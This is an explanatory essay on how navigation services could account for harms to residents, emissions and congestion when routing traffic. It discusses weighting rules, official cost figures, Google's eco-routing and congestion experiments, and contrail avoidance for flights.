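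Waze's claim about public streets also leaves out that many of them used to be quiet because few drivers knew about them. A town now has to pay for speed humps to keep them quiet.

### When changing the road isn't enough

The division of labour works best when one authority controls both the shortcut and the roads around it, and when the problem lasts long enough to justify construction. For example, if commuters use a street every weekday to avoid one set of traffic lights, the council can retime the lights, lower speeds on the street and check the traffic a month later.

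It works badly when traffic changes faster than the town can respond. An app can redirect drivers within minutes of a crash, while a council needs money, public consultation and a contractor before it can build a speed hump. Waze's offer of data might speed this up, and the company told WAVY it had hundreds of local partners. But Bellenguez and colleagues say such partnerships involve only large cities, which would exclude most villages.

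Slowing one shortcut can also shift traffic to another. Suppose a main road takes 16 minutes and three parallel side streets take 13, 14 and 15. If the town adds four minutes to the fastest side street, the app recommends the 14-minute one, and the nuisance moves to people who were not complaining before. The town has to slow all three side streets before the traffic returns to the main road.

If a town's road changes push traffic into another town, the officials who made them don't have to answer for the result. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that their method would probably push traffic elsewhere, since it optimises for one town at a time. A council that minimises through traffic on its own streets leaves neighbouring towns out of its objective, just as the navigation service leaves out residents. A neighbouring town can respond with its own speed humps, and drivers will then go to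 whichever town has done the least. Local road changes are the wrong way to reduce carbon dioxide, which does the same harm wherever a car emits it, and humps that make cars brake and accelerate may even increase emissions.

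## How can a cost be put into the objective?

A navigation company could include harm to residents directly in its routing score, instead of leaving towns to slow their streets. It would need an estimate of the harm on each road and a rule for balancing that harm against travel time. Four rules are common, and they can produce different routes from the same estimates.

### Adding the harm to the travel time

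A weighted sum converts time and harm into one unit and adds them. The score of a route $P$, which the search minimises, is

$$J(P) = v\,T(P) + w\,H(P)$$

where $T(P)$ is the travel time, $v$ is the value of a minute and $H(P)$ is the amount of harm. The weight $w$ says how much money one unit of harm is worth.

In the village example, a minute is worth 20 cents, and $H$ can count passages through the village. The village route scores 13 × 0.20 + $w$ = 2.60 + $w$ euros, and the motorway scores 16 × 0.20 = 3.20 euros. The search therefore returns the village route if $w$ is below 0.60 euros per passage and the motorway if it is above. If $w$ matches what the residents lose per passage, the search sends drivers through the village only when they gain more than the residents lose. Like the marginal-cost toll, the weight counts a harm to other people, but nobody has to pay it.

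The harm on a route is the sum of the harm on its roads, so a company can include it in each edge cost and leave Dijkstra's algorithm unchanged. Avci, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Travel Time—Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice*, did this for New York City with the edge cost

$$t\,(1 - \alpha + \alpha\, q)$$

Here $t$ is the time to drive the road and $q$ is the modelled concentration of fine particulates from traffic. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the fastest route, and setting it to 1 gives the route with the lowest exposure. Across 790,103 pairs of places, the lowest-exposure route typically took 28% longer than the fastest one and cut exposure by 42%.

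That exposure is the traveller's own. Avci and colleagues found that the healthier routes favour local streets, where the air is cleaner, while the fastest routes mostly use highways. A driver who takes the healthier route breathes less pollution but brings exhaust to the people who live on those streets. The model holds traffic and pollution fixed, so it doesn't count this added exhaust. A weighted sum can therefore make things worse for residents if it includes only the traveller's exposure.

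### A route that no weight selects

Suppose a driver can take the high street, an avenue or a bypass. The routes' travel times in minutes and exposures are (10, 10), (14, 6) and (16, 0), respectively. If $w$ is the number of minutes that one unit of exposure is worth, each route's score is its time plus $w$ times its exposure.

| Weight | High street | Avenue | Bypass | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
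| 0.3 | 13.0 | 15.8 | 16.0 | High street |
| 0.5 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 | High street |
| 0.6 | 16.0 | 17.6 | 16.0 | Tie between high street and bypass |
| 0.8 | 18.0 | 18.8 | 16.0 | Bypass |
| 1.2 | 22.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 | Bypass |

The avenue beats the high street only if $14 + 6w < 10 + 10w$, which means $w > 1$. It beats the bypass only if $14 + 6w < 16$, which means $w < 1/3$. No weight meets both conditions, so the search never returns the avenue. As the weight passes 0.6, the choice switches directly from the high street to the bypass, and exposure falls from 10 to 0.

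The avenue is nevertheless Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other route improves on it in one measure without being worse in the other. Avci and colleagues prove that a weighted sum returns only Pareto-optimal routes, provided that time and exposure both have positive weight. They also note that some Pareto-optimal routes are not returned at any weighting. On a graph of time against exposure, the straight line from the high street to the bypass passes through an exposure of 3.3 at 14 minutes. The avenue's exposure is 6, which is above the line, so at every weighting either the high street or the bypass has a lower weighted sum.

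If every unit of exposure does the same harm, the avenue never has the lowest total cost, so the search can skip it without missing the best route. But if only exposure above 7 harms people, the avenue is the fastest harmless route, and no weight will make the search choose it.

### Setting a limit

A designer can instead minimise time among the routes that keep exposure below a limit $L$:

$$\min_P\ T(P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E(P) \le L$$

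A limit of 7 excludes the high street, so the search returns the avenue, which is two minutes faster than the bypass. *Optimization Toolbox*, a manual for the mathematical software Matlab, presents this method as a way to find some of the solutions that weighted sums miss.

With exposure capped at 7, the designer no longer needs an exchange rate between minutes and exposure, but does need a reason for choosing 7. A medical threshold would be a good one. Without it, the rule treats similar routes very differently. It rejects a route with an exposure of 7.1 even if that route would save an hour, and it gives no credit for reducing exposure from 6.9 to zero. If every route exceeds the limit, the search returns no route.

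Limits also make the search harder. Dijkstra's algorithm keeps only the fastest route to each junction, but a slower route may now be needed because it has used less of the exposure allowance. The software has to keep both, and the number of routes it keeps can grow quickly. No known method is fast on every map. Real maps can be easier, and *Multi-Objective Search* (2025), a survey of the field, cites work that made exact searches of this kind practical for bicycle routes.

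A limit on each trip doesn't limit the total. Five hundred cars an hour can each stay below the permitted exposure and together keep a street awake. To limit traffic through the village to 100 cars an hour, a company would have to coordinate its users' trips and decide which 100 drivers get the shortcut. It would also have to know how many drivers rival services were sending there.

### Ranking the aims

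In a strict priority order, the search settles the most important aim before it considers the next. If speed comes first, exposure only breaks ties between equally fast routes. A designer can give it more influence by permitting some slack $s$ on the fastest time $T^*$:

$$\min_P\ E(P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad T(P) \le T^* + s$$

The fastest of the three routes takes 10 minutes. The search returns the high street with no slack, the avenue with 4 minutes of slack, and the bypass with 6 minutes. In the village example, 3 minutes of slack keeps the driver on the motorway.

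The designer has to choose the order and the slack, but a rough measure of exposure is enough, because the search only compares routes to find which has less. Drivers can also understand a promise that the trip will never take more than four minutes longer. The weakness is that the search will use the slack even for a tiny reduction in exposure. If the only alternative to the high street took 14 minutes and had an exposure of 9.9, the driver would lose 4 minutes for a 1% reduction.

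Reversing the order can be worse. With exposure first and no slack, a driver might have to make a three-hour loop to avoid passing one house. If a designer ranks ten aims this way, the first two or three will usually leave only one route, so the others will have no effect.

### Showing every reasonable route

Software can also list all the Pareto-optimal routes and leave the trade-off to a person. At each junction, it keeps every combination of time and exposure unless another is at least as good on both and better on one. The designer has to know each road's time and exposure, but doesn't need weights, limits or a ranking.

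The list of Pareto-optimal routes can become too long to read. Suppose a trip has 10 stretches, each with a fast road and a quiet one. On the first stretch, the quiet road takes 1 minute longer and reduces exposure by 1 unit, and both differences double with each stretch after that. Every combination of roads then has a different total time, and each extra minute reduces exposure by one unit, so all 1,024 routes are Pareto-optimal. With 20 stretches, there would be more than a million.

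More measures usually make the list longer. *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning* (2026) uses five that matter to map users (distance, live travel time, tolls, traffic lights and turns) and notes that the time to compute the full set grows exponentially. Avci and colleagues produce a shorter list by searching with a series of weights, which gave a median of five routes per trip in New York. But their list would omit the avenue. *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (2026) instead learns a user's preferences interactively.

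A list of Pareto-optimal routes suits costs that fall on the person choosing, such as tolls or a steep climb in a wheelchair. It does little for the village residents, because the village street and the motorway are both on the list, and a driver can still choose the street to save three minutes and leave the residents with the noise. The list could be much more useful to a council choosing a lorry route, because the council answers to people on all the streets.

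### Where the weights come from

Governments already put prices on time and harm in order to decide which roads to build, and a routing company could borrow their figures.

Analysts put a value on time by looking at wages or by asking people what they would pay for a faster trip. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2025) set out new British figures, due to take effect in May 2026. At 2023 prices, an hour is worth £87.00 for a lorry and £22.83 for a van carrying freight. The lorry figure is based on what haulage businesses said they would pay, whereas the previous method counted only the cost of employing the driver. The department recommends testing each project with values 15% higher and lower.

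At these values, the three-minute village shortcut is worth £1.14 to a van and £4.35 to a lorry. A weight of £2 per passage for both vehicles would keep the van on the motorway and send the lorry through the village. This would hold across the 15% range, since the lorry's saving would still be at least £3.70. The company would need a higher weight for lorries to reflect the greater harm they do.

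Official values of passengers' time differ even within one country. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, uses $16.45 an hour for public transport passengers. It lists federal values of $21.80 for local personal travel and $28.20 for personal travel between cities.

The German Environment Agency's *Handbook on Environmental Value Factors* (Eser, Matthey and Bünger, 2025) gives costs for pollution and noise. It puts the health damage from a tonne of fine particulates from road traffic at 511,600 euros in densely populated areas and 86,600 euros in rural ones. A company that applied one national average everywhere would therefore send too many cars past city homes.

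The handbook gives no figure for noise per kilometre, because a bypass can add kilometres and still reduce the noise that reaches people. To compare two routes, an analyst has to model how sound from each reaches nearby homes. The handbook then gives a yearly cost per person, which for annoyance from road traffic is 183 euros at 55 to 59 decibels and 348 euros at 65 to 69.

These figures allow a rough check of the village example. Suppose 200 people live along the street, and 500,000 diverted cars a year raise their average noise from 57 to 67 decibels. The added annoyance costs 200 × (348 − 183) = 33,000 euros a year, or 6.6 cents a car. About 1,800 people would have to live there before annoyance alone reached the 60 cents at which the route changes. The full weight would be higher because it would also include disturbed sleep, exhaust and crashes, but 1 euro a car now looks rather high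 for a small village.

Dividing the total by the number of cars gives the average cost, but a search needs the marginal cost, which is the harm from one more car. For noise, the two can differ a lot. Doubling traffic from 100 to 200 cars an hour adds 3 decibels, as does doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000, so each extra car adds much less on the busier road. The *Handbook on the external costs of transport* (2019), by the Dutch research consultancy CE Delft, gives marginal figures as well as totals and averages. EUSALP's *Study on the external costs generated by transport in the alpine corridors* reports that traffic does disproportionate harm in narrow Alpine valleys, so national figures probably understate the harm in a place like Uri.

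CE Delft's *Environmental Prices Handbook* (2024) also lists lower, central and upper prices for more than 500 substances. In April 2025, CE Delft corrected a technical error in the valuation of human health (*Erratum Environmental Prices Handbook*, 2025). A company that had copied the original figures into its edge costs would have needed to replace them.

### The price of a tonne of carbon dioxide

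The social cost of carbon is an estimate of the worldwide damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. For emissions in 2026, Eser and colleagues recommend 1,000 euros if the welfare of future generations counts as much as that of people alive today. If welfare counts for 1% less with each year of delay, the figure is 350 euros. At that rate, welfare 60 years from now counts 55% as much as welfare today.

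For an average petrol car, the greenhouse gases from driving cost 16.09 cents a kilometre at the higher figure and 5.58 cents at the lower one. This difference can change which route is cheaper. Suppose a driver can take a 30-kilometre motorway in 18 minutes or a 20-kilometre direct road in 29. The motorway saves 11 minutes, worth 2.20 euros at 12 euros an hour. If fuel costs 12 cents a kilometre, the extra 10 kilometres cost 1.20 euros in fuel, so the motorway is 1.00 euro cheaper before greenhouse gases are counted. The gases from those 10 kilometres add 1.61 euros at the higher figure, which makes the direct road cheaper, but only 0.56 euros at the lower one, which leaves the motorway cheaper.

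| Value of future welfare | Extra climate cost of the motorway | Extra fuel and climate cost | Time saved | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% less per year | €0.56 | €1.76 | €2.20 | Motorway |
| Same as today | €1.61 | €2.81 | €2.20 | Direct road |

The two rows rest on different moral views about people who aren't born yet, so we can't choose between them by measuring more accurately. Better models could change both figures, though. Eser and colleagues think both are likely to be serious underestimates, because the climate model behind them leaves out tipping points, migration and extreme weather, among other things.

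US federal agencies now mostly use no figure for the social cost of carbon. Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that new guidance revoked a value of $190 a ton and barred agencies from pricing climate damage unless the law plainly requires it. The White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) quotes the order's criticism that the calculation has logical flaws, a poor scientific basis and no foundation in legislation. Lisa Friedman reported the economist Michael Greenstone's objection that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. If a routing company dropped the figure from its weighted sum, that would have the same effect as setting its weight to zero.

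### Pricing emissions in a delivery fleet

Delivery companies have to decide which vehicle serves which customers and in what order. The classical version of this problem minimises distance. Bektaş and Laporte (2011), in *The Pollution-Routing Problem*, added the costs of fuel, greenhouse gas emissions and drivers' time, and made the speed on each leg part of the decision. In outline, the total cost is

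$$\sum_{(i,j)} (c_f + c_e)\big[a_{ij}(m + f_{ij}) + b\,v_{ij}^2\big]\,d_{ij} \;+\; p\,\tau$$

The sum covers every leg that a vehicle drives from stop $i$ to stop $j$, where $d_{ij}$ is the length of the leg. The square bracket gives the energy the vehicle needs per kilometre. One part grows with the weight of the empty vehicle, $m$, and its load, $f_{ij}$, multiplied by a factor $a_{ij}$ for slope and rolling resistance. The other part comes from air resistance and grows with the square of the speed $v_{ij}$. The prices of fuel and emissions per unit of energy are $c_f$ and $c_e$. The last term is the hourly wage $p$ times the drivers' total hours $\tau$.

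Because load matters, it can pay to deliver a heavy order early even if the trip becomes longer. Speed involves a different trade-off, since driving slowly saves fuel but costs more in wages. If nothing else restricts the speed on a leg, setting the derivative of its cost to zero gives the cheapest one:

$$v^* = \left(\frac{p}{2b\,(c_f + c_e)}\right)^{1/3}$$

Bektaş and Laporte tested their models on realistic delivery problems. The plan with the lowest emissions was not necessarily the cheapest to operate, and the cost of carbon dioxide seemed to matter less than the cost of fuel or labour. More energy could be saved when customers' orders varied widely in size. *The Pollution-Routing Problem* also reports that the new problem is much harder to solve exactly than the classical routing problem, but that solving it can lower a company's total costs.

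The finding about carbon dioxide depends on the price assigned to it. Burning a litre of diesel produces about 2.6 kilograms of the gas, so a price of 30 euros a tonne adds 8 cents to a litre. If diesel costs 1.60 euros a litre, this lowers the cheapest speed by less than 2%. The German handbook's price of 350 euros lowers it by 14%, and a price of 1,000 euros by more than a quarter. With today's official figures, carbon dioxide could therefore cost a fleet more than its fuel.

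Franceschetti, Honhon and colleagues added peak-hour congestion to the model, which slows vehicles and raises their emissions. But the cost still covers only fuel, emissions and drivers. It has no term for the people who live along the road, so a fleet could reduce its emissions by driving through the village.

### Are some things beyond price?

Putting a price on a harm implies that the harm is acceptable whenever somebody else gains enough from it. Many people would reject this for a child's safety outside a school, or for a night's sleep. On their view, residents have a claim not to suffer certain harms, and saving 500 strangers a minute each doesn't override that claim, even if the gains add up to more than the harm.

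Prices can also favour the rich. Eser and colleagues assume that people with higher incomes will pay more to avoid pain and suffering, with an elasticity of 0.85, and they advise users outside Germany to adjust the figures to local incomes. Suppose a planner made the same adjustment for two villages, one with half the income of the other. A weight of 1 euro per passage in the richer village would become $0.5^{0.85}$ euros, or about 55 cents, in the poorer one. With the switching point at 60 cents, the search would send drivers through the poorer village instead of the richer one. The planner could avoid this by using the same figure for both.

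Economists usually reply that refusing to name a price doesn't avoid the trade-off. Suppose a planner bans through traffic from the village. When the motorway takes 16 minutes, the ban delays each driver by 3 minutes, which costs 60 cents. When it takes three hours, the delay is 167 minutes, which costs 33.40 euros. A planner who keeps the ban on both days has decided that keeping one car out of the village is worth at least 33.40 euros, and one who lifts it on the bad day has decided that it is worth less. A priority order involves the same kind of decision, since allowing 4 minutes of slack means sacrificing up to 80 cents of a driver's time to reduce exposure.

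The reply is right that every rule gives something up, but it doesn't follow that every rule is equivalent to putting a weight on exposure. The limit of 7 moves a driver from the high street to the avenue, which adds 1 minute for each unit of exposure removed. It doesn't move the driver on to the bypass, although that would add only 20 seconds per unit. No single weight would produce both decisions, but both make sense if people have a right to protection from exposure above 7 and not below it.

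A price inferred from a limit is also a poor measure of the harm itself. Eser and colleagues point out that a weaker environmental target costs less to meet, even though the remaining pollution does as much damage as before. If a council relaxed its limit from 7 to 10, drivers could use the high street again and the implied price of exposure would fall, but residents would breathe the same air as they did before there was any limit.

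## What happened when operators changed what they optimise?

Google has twice changed how Maps ranks routes to account for something other than the driver's own travel time. It added a permanent feature that factors in fuel use, and it ran a six-month experiment that steered drivers away from busy roads. Airlines have tried a similar change in flight planning to avoid the long-lasting clouds that aircraft exhaust can form.

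### Google's fuel-efficient routes

Google introduced eco-routing in the United States in 2021. It said Maps would recommend the route with the lowest carbon footprint if it took about as long as the fastest one. If it took much longer, the app would show both and let the driver choose. This rule puts travel time first but uses fuel consumption to choose between routes that are almost equally fast.

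Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* that an eco-routing system has two parts. A model estimates the energy a vehicle uses on each stretch of road from factors such as speed and gradient, and a search then finds the route with the lowest total. *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* notes that such a service may favour roads where a car can hold a steady speed. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) cites a comparison in which routing by fuel and similar measures might cut fuel use by about 5%.

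Google forecast in 2021 that eco-routing could avoid more than a million tons of carbon emissions a year. Measuring the actual savings requires comparing the fuel a driver burned on the recommended route with the fuel they would have burned otherwise, which nobody can observe. Suppose a trip emits 2.0 kilograms of carbon dioxide on the recommended route and 2.2 on the fastest one. The app saves 200 grams if the driver would otherwise have taken the fastest route, but nothing if they would have taken the recommended route anyway. It is risky to assume that drivers would have taken the fastest route, because the route with the lowest predicted time exactly matched only 39% of the trips that Google's engineers studied.

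The comparison also leaves out the effect on other cars. A driver who moves to a cleaner road may slow the cars already on it, and the estimate for that driver's trip doesn't count the extra fuel those cars burn.

### Everyone's own cleanest route

*Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*, from the University of Minnesota's Center for Transportation Studies, makes this criticism of Google directly. It describes a project led by the engineer Michael Levin, who found in preliminary work that emissions can be higher when all drivers minimise their own emissions than when they all minimise their own travel time.

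In an invented example, a thousand drivers can each take a motorway or a shorter road through a town. The motorway always takes 20 minutes, and each car on it emits 3 kilograms of carbon dioxide. With $x$ cars on it, the town road takes $10 + x/50$ minutes, and each car emits $1.5 + x/500$ kilograms.

| Traffic pattern | Cars on the town road | CO2 per car there | Total CO2 | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
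| Each driver minimises own time | 500 | 2.50 kg | 2,750 kg | 20.0 min |
| Each driver minimises own CO2 | 750 | 3.00 kg | 3,000 kg | 23.8 min |
| Lowest total CO2 | 375 | 2.25 kg | 2,719 kg | 19.1 min |

With 500 cars on each road, a driver who switches from the motorway to the town road cuts their own emissions from 3 kilograms to 2.5. But the extra car adds 2 grams to the emissions of each of the 500 cars already there, or 1 kilogram altogether, so the switch raises total emissions by half a kilogram. Drivers who consider only their own emissions keep switching until a trip on the town road emits as much as one on the motorway. By then total emissions are 9% higher than under fastest-route navigation, and the average trip is almost four minutes longer.

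The remedy has the same form as the marginal-cost toll. If each car emits $e(x)$ on a road with $x$ cars, the edge cost should be

$$e(x) + x\,e'(x)$$

where the second term is the extra pollution that one more car causes the others to emit. Levin's project aims to estimate this term quickly enough for live navigation. With correct estimates, the method is guaranteed to find the traffic pattern with the lowest total emissions. Correct estimates are hard to get, because the service has to predict how each driver's choice will affect congestion for everybody else, so the project uses an approximation.

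The example depends on the cleaner road being the one that clogs. If the motorway clogged and the town road didn't, drivers who minimised their own emissions would lower the total. Settling the criticism therefore requires calculations for real cities, not just theory.

### Six American cities

Shi and colleagues computed two user equilibria for each of six US cities, using real road networks and data on where commuters live and work. Drivers minimise time alone in the first equilibrium and a weighted combination of time and carbon in the second. The researchers then repeated the calculation for future populations.

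Eco-routing lowered total emissions, so these results don't support the fear that Google's change has increased them. Earlier research cited by Shi and colleagues is more mixed. Ahn and Rakha (2013) found that eco-routing cut fuel use and emissions across the network in most cases, with larger cuts as more drivers adopted it. Antúnez and Levin (2023) found that, as adoption rose, emissions could increase in some cities and decrease in others. In the Italian simulations by Cornacchia and colleagues, TomTom's eco setting did best in heavy Roman traffic at 70% adoption. Most of the evidence suggests that eco-routing reduces emissions, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the city.

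Eco-routing can reduce emissions and still not be worth the extra travel time. Shi and colleagues compare the relative change in emissions with the relative change in travel time and conclude that eco-routing is already inefficient in certain cities and will become so in others as they grow. If the average trip took 5% longer to save 1% of emissions, for example, a city could probably find better ways to cut carbon.

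In most of the cities, emissions also grew faster than population, regardless of how drivers chose their routes. As the population grew, drivers using eco-routing increasingly picked shorter routes, and a few roads became bottlenecks. Widening these roads, which made up 0.46% of the links in the network, cut emissions by 3% and travel time by 28%.

The 28% cut in travel time is a reason to doubt the 3% saving. In the model, the total number of trips depends only on population, so faster roads don't lead anyone to drive more. In reality, a cut that large would very likely lead some people to make extra trips or live further from work, and a fairly small increase in driving would cancel the saving. The model measures emissions, travel time, distance and how full the roads are, but not whether the shorter routes pass more homes.

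### A measure that rewards idling

The unit used to measure emissions can also lead a routing algorithm to choose poor routes. In *Routing Around the Queue*, Maglaras, Boustras and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which roadside devices collect reports of travel time and carbon dioxide from passing cars, then advise other cars on routes. As originally described, the system measured carbon dioxide per second. A car waiting at a red light emits very little per second, so a jammed street could appear to have low emissions.

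A search that minimises a car's average emissions per second can send drivers onto a congested street even when they would emit less in total on a clear one. Suppose a car crosses a clear street in 50 seconds, emitting 2 grams a second, for a total of 100 grams. On a congested street of the same length, it drives for 50 seconds, emitting at the same rate, and then idles for 100 seconds at half a gram a second. Its total rises to 150 grams, but its average falls to 1 gram a second.

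Maglaras and colleagues replaced the measure with emissions per metre driven. A long detour can have low emissions per metre but high total emissions, so the score must also account for distance, as it does in this system.

They also found that the system treated roads without data as if they were clear. A device that had data for one road but not another would compare a real measurement with an optimistic default, and could send cars off a good road onto a bad one. They fixed the worst cases by making the device ignore new data on an alternative road until it also had data on the road the car was about to take. The same problem can arise with any cost that a company adds street by street. If it has noise estimates for only half a town and enters zero for the rest, the search will favour the streets without estimates.

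With these corrections, the researchers simulated a direct road with two sets of traffic lights and a bypass that was 6% longer but had no lights. In light traffic, the system made no clear difference to total emissions. In heavy traffic, it cut them by 3.28%. Cars that started on the direct road emitted 7.7% less on average, but cars that started on the bypass emitted 10.4% more, because the system wrongly moved nearly half of them. The simulation used only 213 cars on an invented network, so the percentages mean little for a real city. The contrast between light and heavy traffic is more useful because it fits the obvious explanation that drivers gain most from leaving a road when its queue is long.

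### Less carbon dioxide, more exhaust near homes

Nitrogen oxides, unlike carbon dioxide, do most harm where people breathe them. The shortest route often burns the least fuel, but it often goes through the middle of a town, so choosing it can expose more people to nitrogen oxides.

Pérez-Prada, Monzón and Valdés (2017) simulated this conflict for the Madrid region in *Managing Traffic Flows for Cleaner Cities*. When 90% of drivers used eco-routing in congested traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about a tenth and nitrogen oxide emissions by somewhat more. Yet the population's exposure to nitrogen oxides rose by about a fifth, because the drivers chose shorter routes through the densely populated centre. A company that reported only emissions would have missed this increase.

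At the prices in the German Environment Agency's handbook, the climate benefit of a shortcut can be close in value to the harm it does to people living along it. In the village of 200 people, each diverted car caused noise annoyance worth 6.6 cents. At the lower of the handbook's two climate prices, an average petrol car does that much climate damage in about 1.2 kilometres of driving. A shortcut through the village would therefore have to save at least 1.2 kilometres to make up for the annoyance alone, and more once exhaust, crashes and lost sleep are counted. At the higher price, saving about 400 metres would make up for the annoyance. The higher price gives more weight to future generations, so a planner who used it would send more cars through the village.

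*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* describes research on routes chosen for safety and for simplicity. Routing for safety made trips more complicated and moved traffic away from areas with more crashes or crime, while routing for simplicity put more traffic on highways.

### Ten cities and a thousand congested segments

Google's second change was meant to reduce the delay that drivers cause one another. Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe the experiment in *The power of collaboration*, and *Nature Cities* published it as *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*. In each of ten large US cities, the researchers picked roughly 100 road segments with recurring congestion. They raised the cost that the routing algorithm assigned to those segments, so that it would prefer alternatives with similar travel times on similar types of road.

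The added cost is much cruder than the marginal-cost toll, because it applies only to segments chosen in advance based on past congestion. But it needs no new search method, and drivers only have to follow the app as usual.

For six months, each whole city switched daily between the altered algorithm and the normal one. Randomly altering individual trips would have been simpler, but it would have understated the benefit, because if half the drivers leave a jammed highway, the other half move faster too. Comparing whole days avoids this problem. Cornacchia and colleagues had pointed out that a company can never repeat the same morning with the app switched off. Alternating over many days is probably the best substitute.

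The change affected under 2% of the trips Google observed. The median increase in speed was about 2% on the targeted segments, where fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5 to 1.0%. Across all affected segments, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. This overall increase matters more, because it suggests that the experiment reduced congestion and didn't just move it to other roads.

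The results varied widely between cities. According to the Dutch technology site iCulture, speeds on the targeted roads in Los Angeles rose by about 4.6%, while other cities improved much less. In San Francisco, the app sent some drivers from Highway 101 to Interstate 280. In Atlanta, it moved traffic from the central highway to more roads, mostly on the edge of the area, with a smaller increase on each.

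Arora and Kreidieh say the gains could save thousands of tons of greenhouse gases per city per year. iCulture gives a lower figure, over a thousand tonnes a year in many of the cities, and notes that Google calculated this saving rather than measuring it. At the German handbook's lower price, a thousand tonnes is worth 350,000 euros, which is small for a city of several million people but large for a change that requires no construction.

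### The drivers who took the slower road

iCulture reports that some of the rerouted drivers lost time, so Arora and Kreidieh's claim that coordinating a small share of trips can "benefit all road users" is too strong. RedState's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), an article on a conservative American opinion site, puts the loss at about 30 seconds a trip and the average saving at 0.25% of a trip. It adds that a commute normally varies 40 times more than that saving from day to day.

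If those figures are right, drivers as a group saved time. In 100 trips of half an hour each, two rerouted drivers lose 30 seconds each, or one minute in total. A saving of 0.25% is 4.5 seconds a trip, or seven and a half minutes over the 100 trips. That is several times the loss, even if the average doesn't already include the rerouted drivers.

Drivers are unlikely to switch to a rival over a loss of 30 seconds that they can't detect, which also weakens the argument that a company would lose users if it considered anybody else. The experiment also shows that Google can steer cars away from a road by raising a penalty in its own software, without waiting for a city to install speed humps. It could apply the same penalty to 100 streets beside schools.

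RedState and the Hungarian motoring site Vezess (*Beismerte a Google*, 2026) both report that the drivers didn't know about the experiment. Arora and Kreidieh don't mention notifying drivers or consulting the ten cities.

The published results cover speed, travel time, fuel and estimated emissions, but not noise, crashes or the exposure of people who live beside the alternative roads. Google's preference for similar types of road should give these residents some protection by keeping most highway traffic on other highways. The added noise was probably slight, since a road with 2% more cars is less than 0.1 decibels louder, which nobody would hear. But twenty extra cars an hour on a street that normally has twenty would add 3 decibels, and a citywide average could easily hide a few streets like that. California has ordered its own study, due by January 2029, of how navigation apps affect crashes,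 road wear and emergency response on local streets, according to El Comercio's *California pone en la mira a Google Maps, Waze y otras apps*.

### Would the time savings last?

Faster roads attract traffic. iCulture points out this risk, but the experiment couldn't measure it well because the improvement came and went from day to day. People may change their habits when a commute stays quicker for years, but they would be unlikely to do so for such an intermittent gain.

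Extra traffic attracted by faster roads could cancel the fuel saving. Suppose that traffic on a road grows by 0.5% for every 1% cut in travel time. A 2% increase in speed would then increase traffic by about 1%, and the fuel used by the extra cars would cancel the whole saving of 0.5 to 1.0% on the targeted segments, even before they slowed the other cars down. The 0.5% figure is only an illustration, and the true response could be smaller for such tiny changes. Some of the time savings would survive in any case, and the people making the new trips would gain something too, but the climate benefit is more fragile.

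Everything known about the results comes from Google. Arora and Kreidieh are Google software engineers, and RedState reports that everyone who wrote the paper works or has worked for Google Research. Google released its statistical code but kept the trip and traffic data confidential. Peer reviewers for *Nature Cities* could judge the design and analysis but couldn't check data they didn't have. The design is strong and the claimed effects are small, which makes the results fairly believable. According to iCulture, Google has not announced that it will make the method standard.

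### Burning more fuel to avoid a cloud

Flight planners try to keep down the cost of fuel and flying time. Burning less fuel also emits less carbon dioxide, but the cheapest route may not be the best one for the climate because of contrails, the white lines of ice that form when water vapour in the exhaust freezes in cold air.

A contrail disappears within minutes in dry air, but in very cold, humid air it can last for hours and spread into a thin sheet of cloud. The cloud traps heat. By day it also reflects sunlight, which offsets some of the warming or even outweighs it, but at night it can only warm. A minority of flights cause most of the contrail warming. The humid layers are often thin, so an aircraft can avoid many of them by flying a few thousand feet higher or lower, though this usually burns some extra fuel.

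A route planner that minimises only fuel does not detour to avoid humid layers, so the least-fuel route can warm the planet more than a route that burns more fuel.

In 2023, Google and American Airlines reported an early trial in which pilots on 70 test flights changed altitude to avoid areas where contrails were predicted to form. Satellite images showed 54% fewer contrails than on flights without the predictions. The flights that tried to avoid contrails burned 2% more fuel, but Google suggested that the increase across a whole airline could be as low as 0.3%, because only some flights would need to change. Seventy flights are enough to show that pilots can avoid contrails, but too few to establish how much warming an airline would prevent. The number of contrails is also only a proxy for warming, since one long-lived contrail at night can cause more warming than several short-lived ones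 by day.

To decide whether a detour is worthwhile, a planner has to compare the heat trapped by a contrail, which lasts hours, with the heat trapped by carbon dioxide from the extra fuel, which stays in the air for centuries. The usual method adds up the heat each traps over a chosen number of years. A contrail traps all its heat on the first day, so its total is the same over any period. A tonne of carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 times as much heat over 100 years as over 20, so the extra fuel looks worse when the planner chooses a longer period.

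Suppose avoiding a contrail burns enough extra fuel to emit 1 tonne of carbon dioxide. The table compares a weak contrail, which traps as much heat as 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide do over 20 years, with a strong one that traps ten times as much.

| Contrail | Period | CO2 that traps the same heat | Extra CO2 from the detour | Route with less warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 years | 2.0 tonnes | 1 tonne | Detour |
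| Weak | 100 years | 0.5 tonnes | 1 tonne | Least fuel |
| Strong | 20 years | 20 tonnes | 1 tonne | Detour |
| Strong | 100 years | 5.4 tonnes | 1 tonne | Detour |

Changing the period reverses the decision for the weak contrail but not for the strong one. Like the price of carbon dioxide, the choice of period depends partly on values, in this case how much people care about warming in the next few decades compared with warming later. If a planner looks only at the temperature a century from now, contrails count for even less, since most of their heat will have escaped by then. An airline could avoid much of this dispute by diverting only the flights likely to form the strongest contrails.

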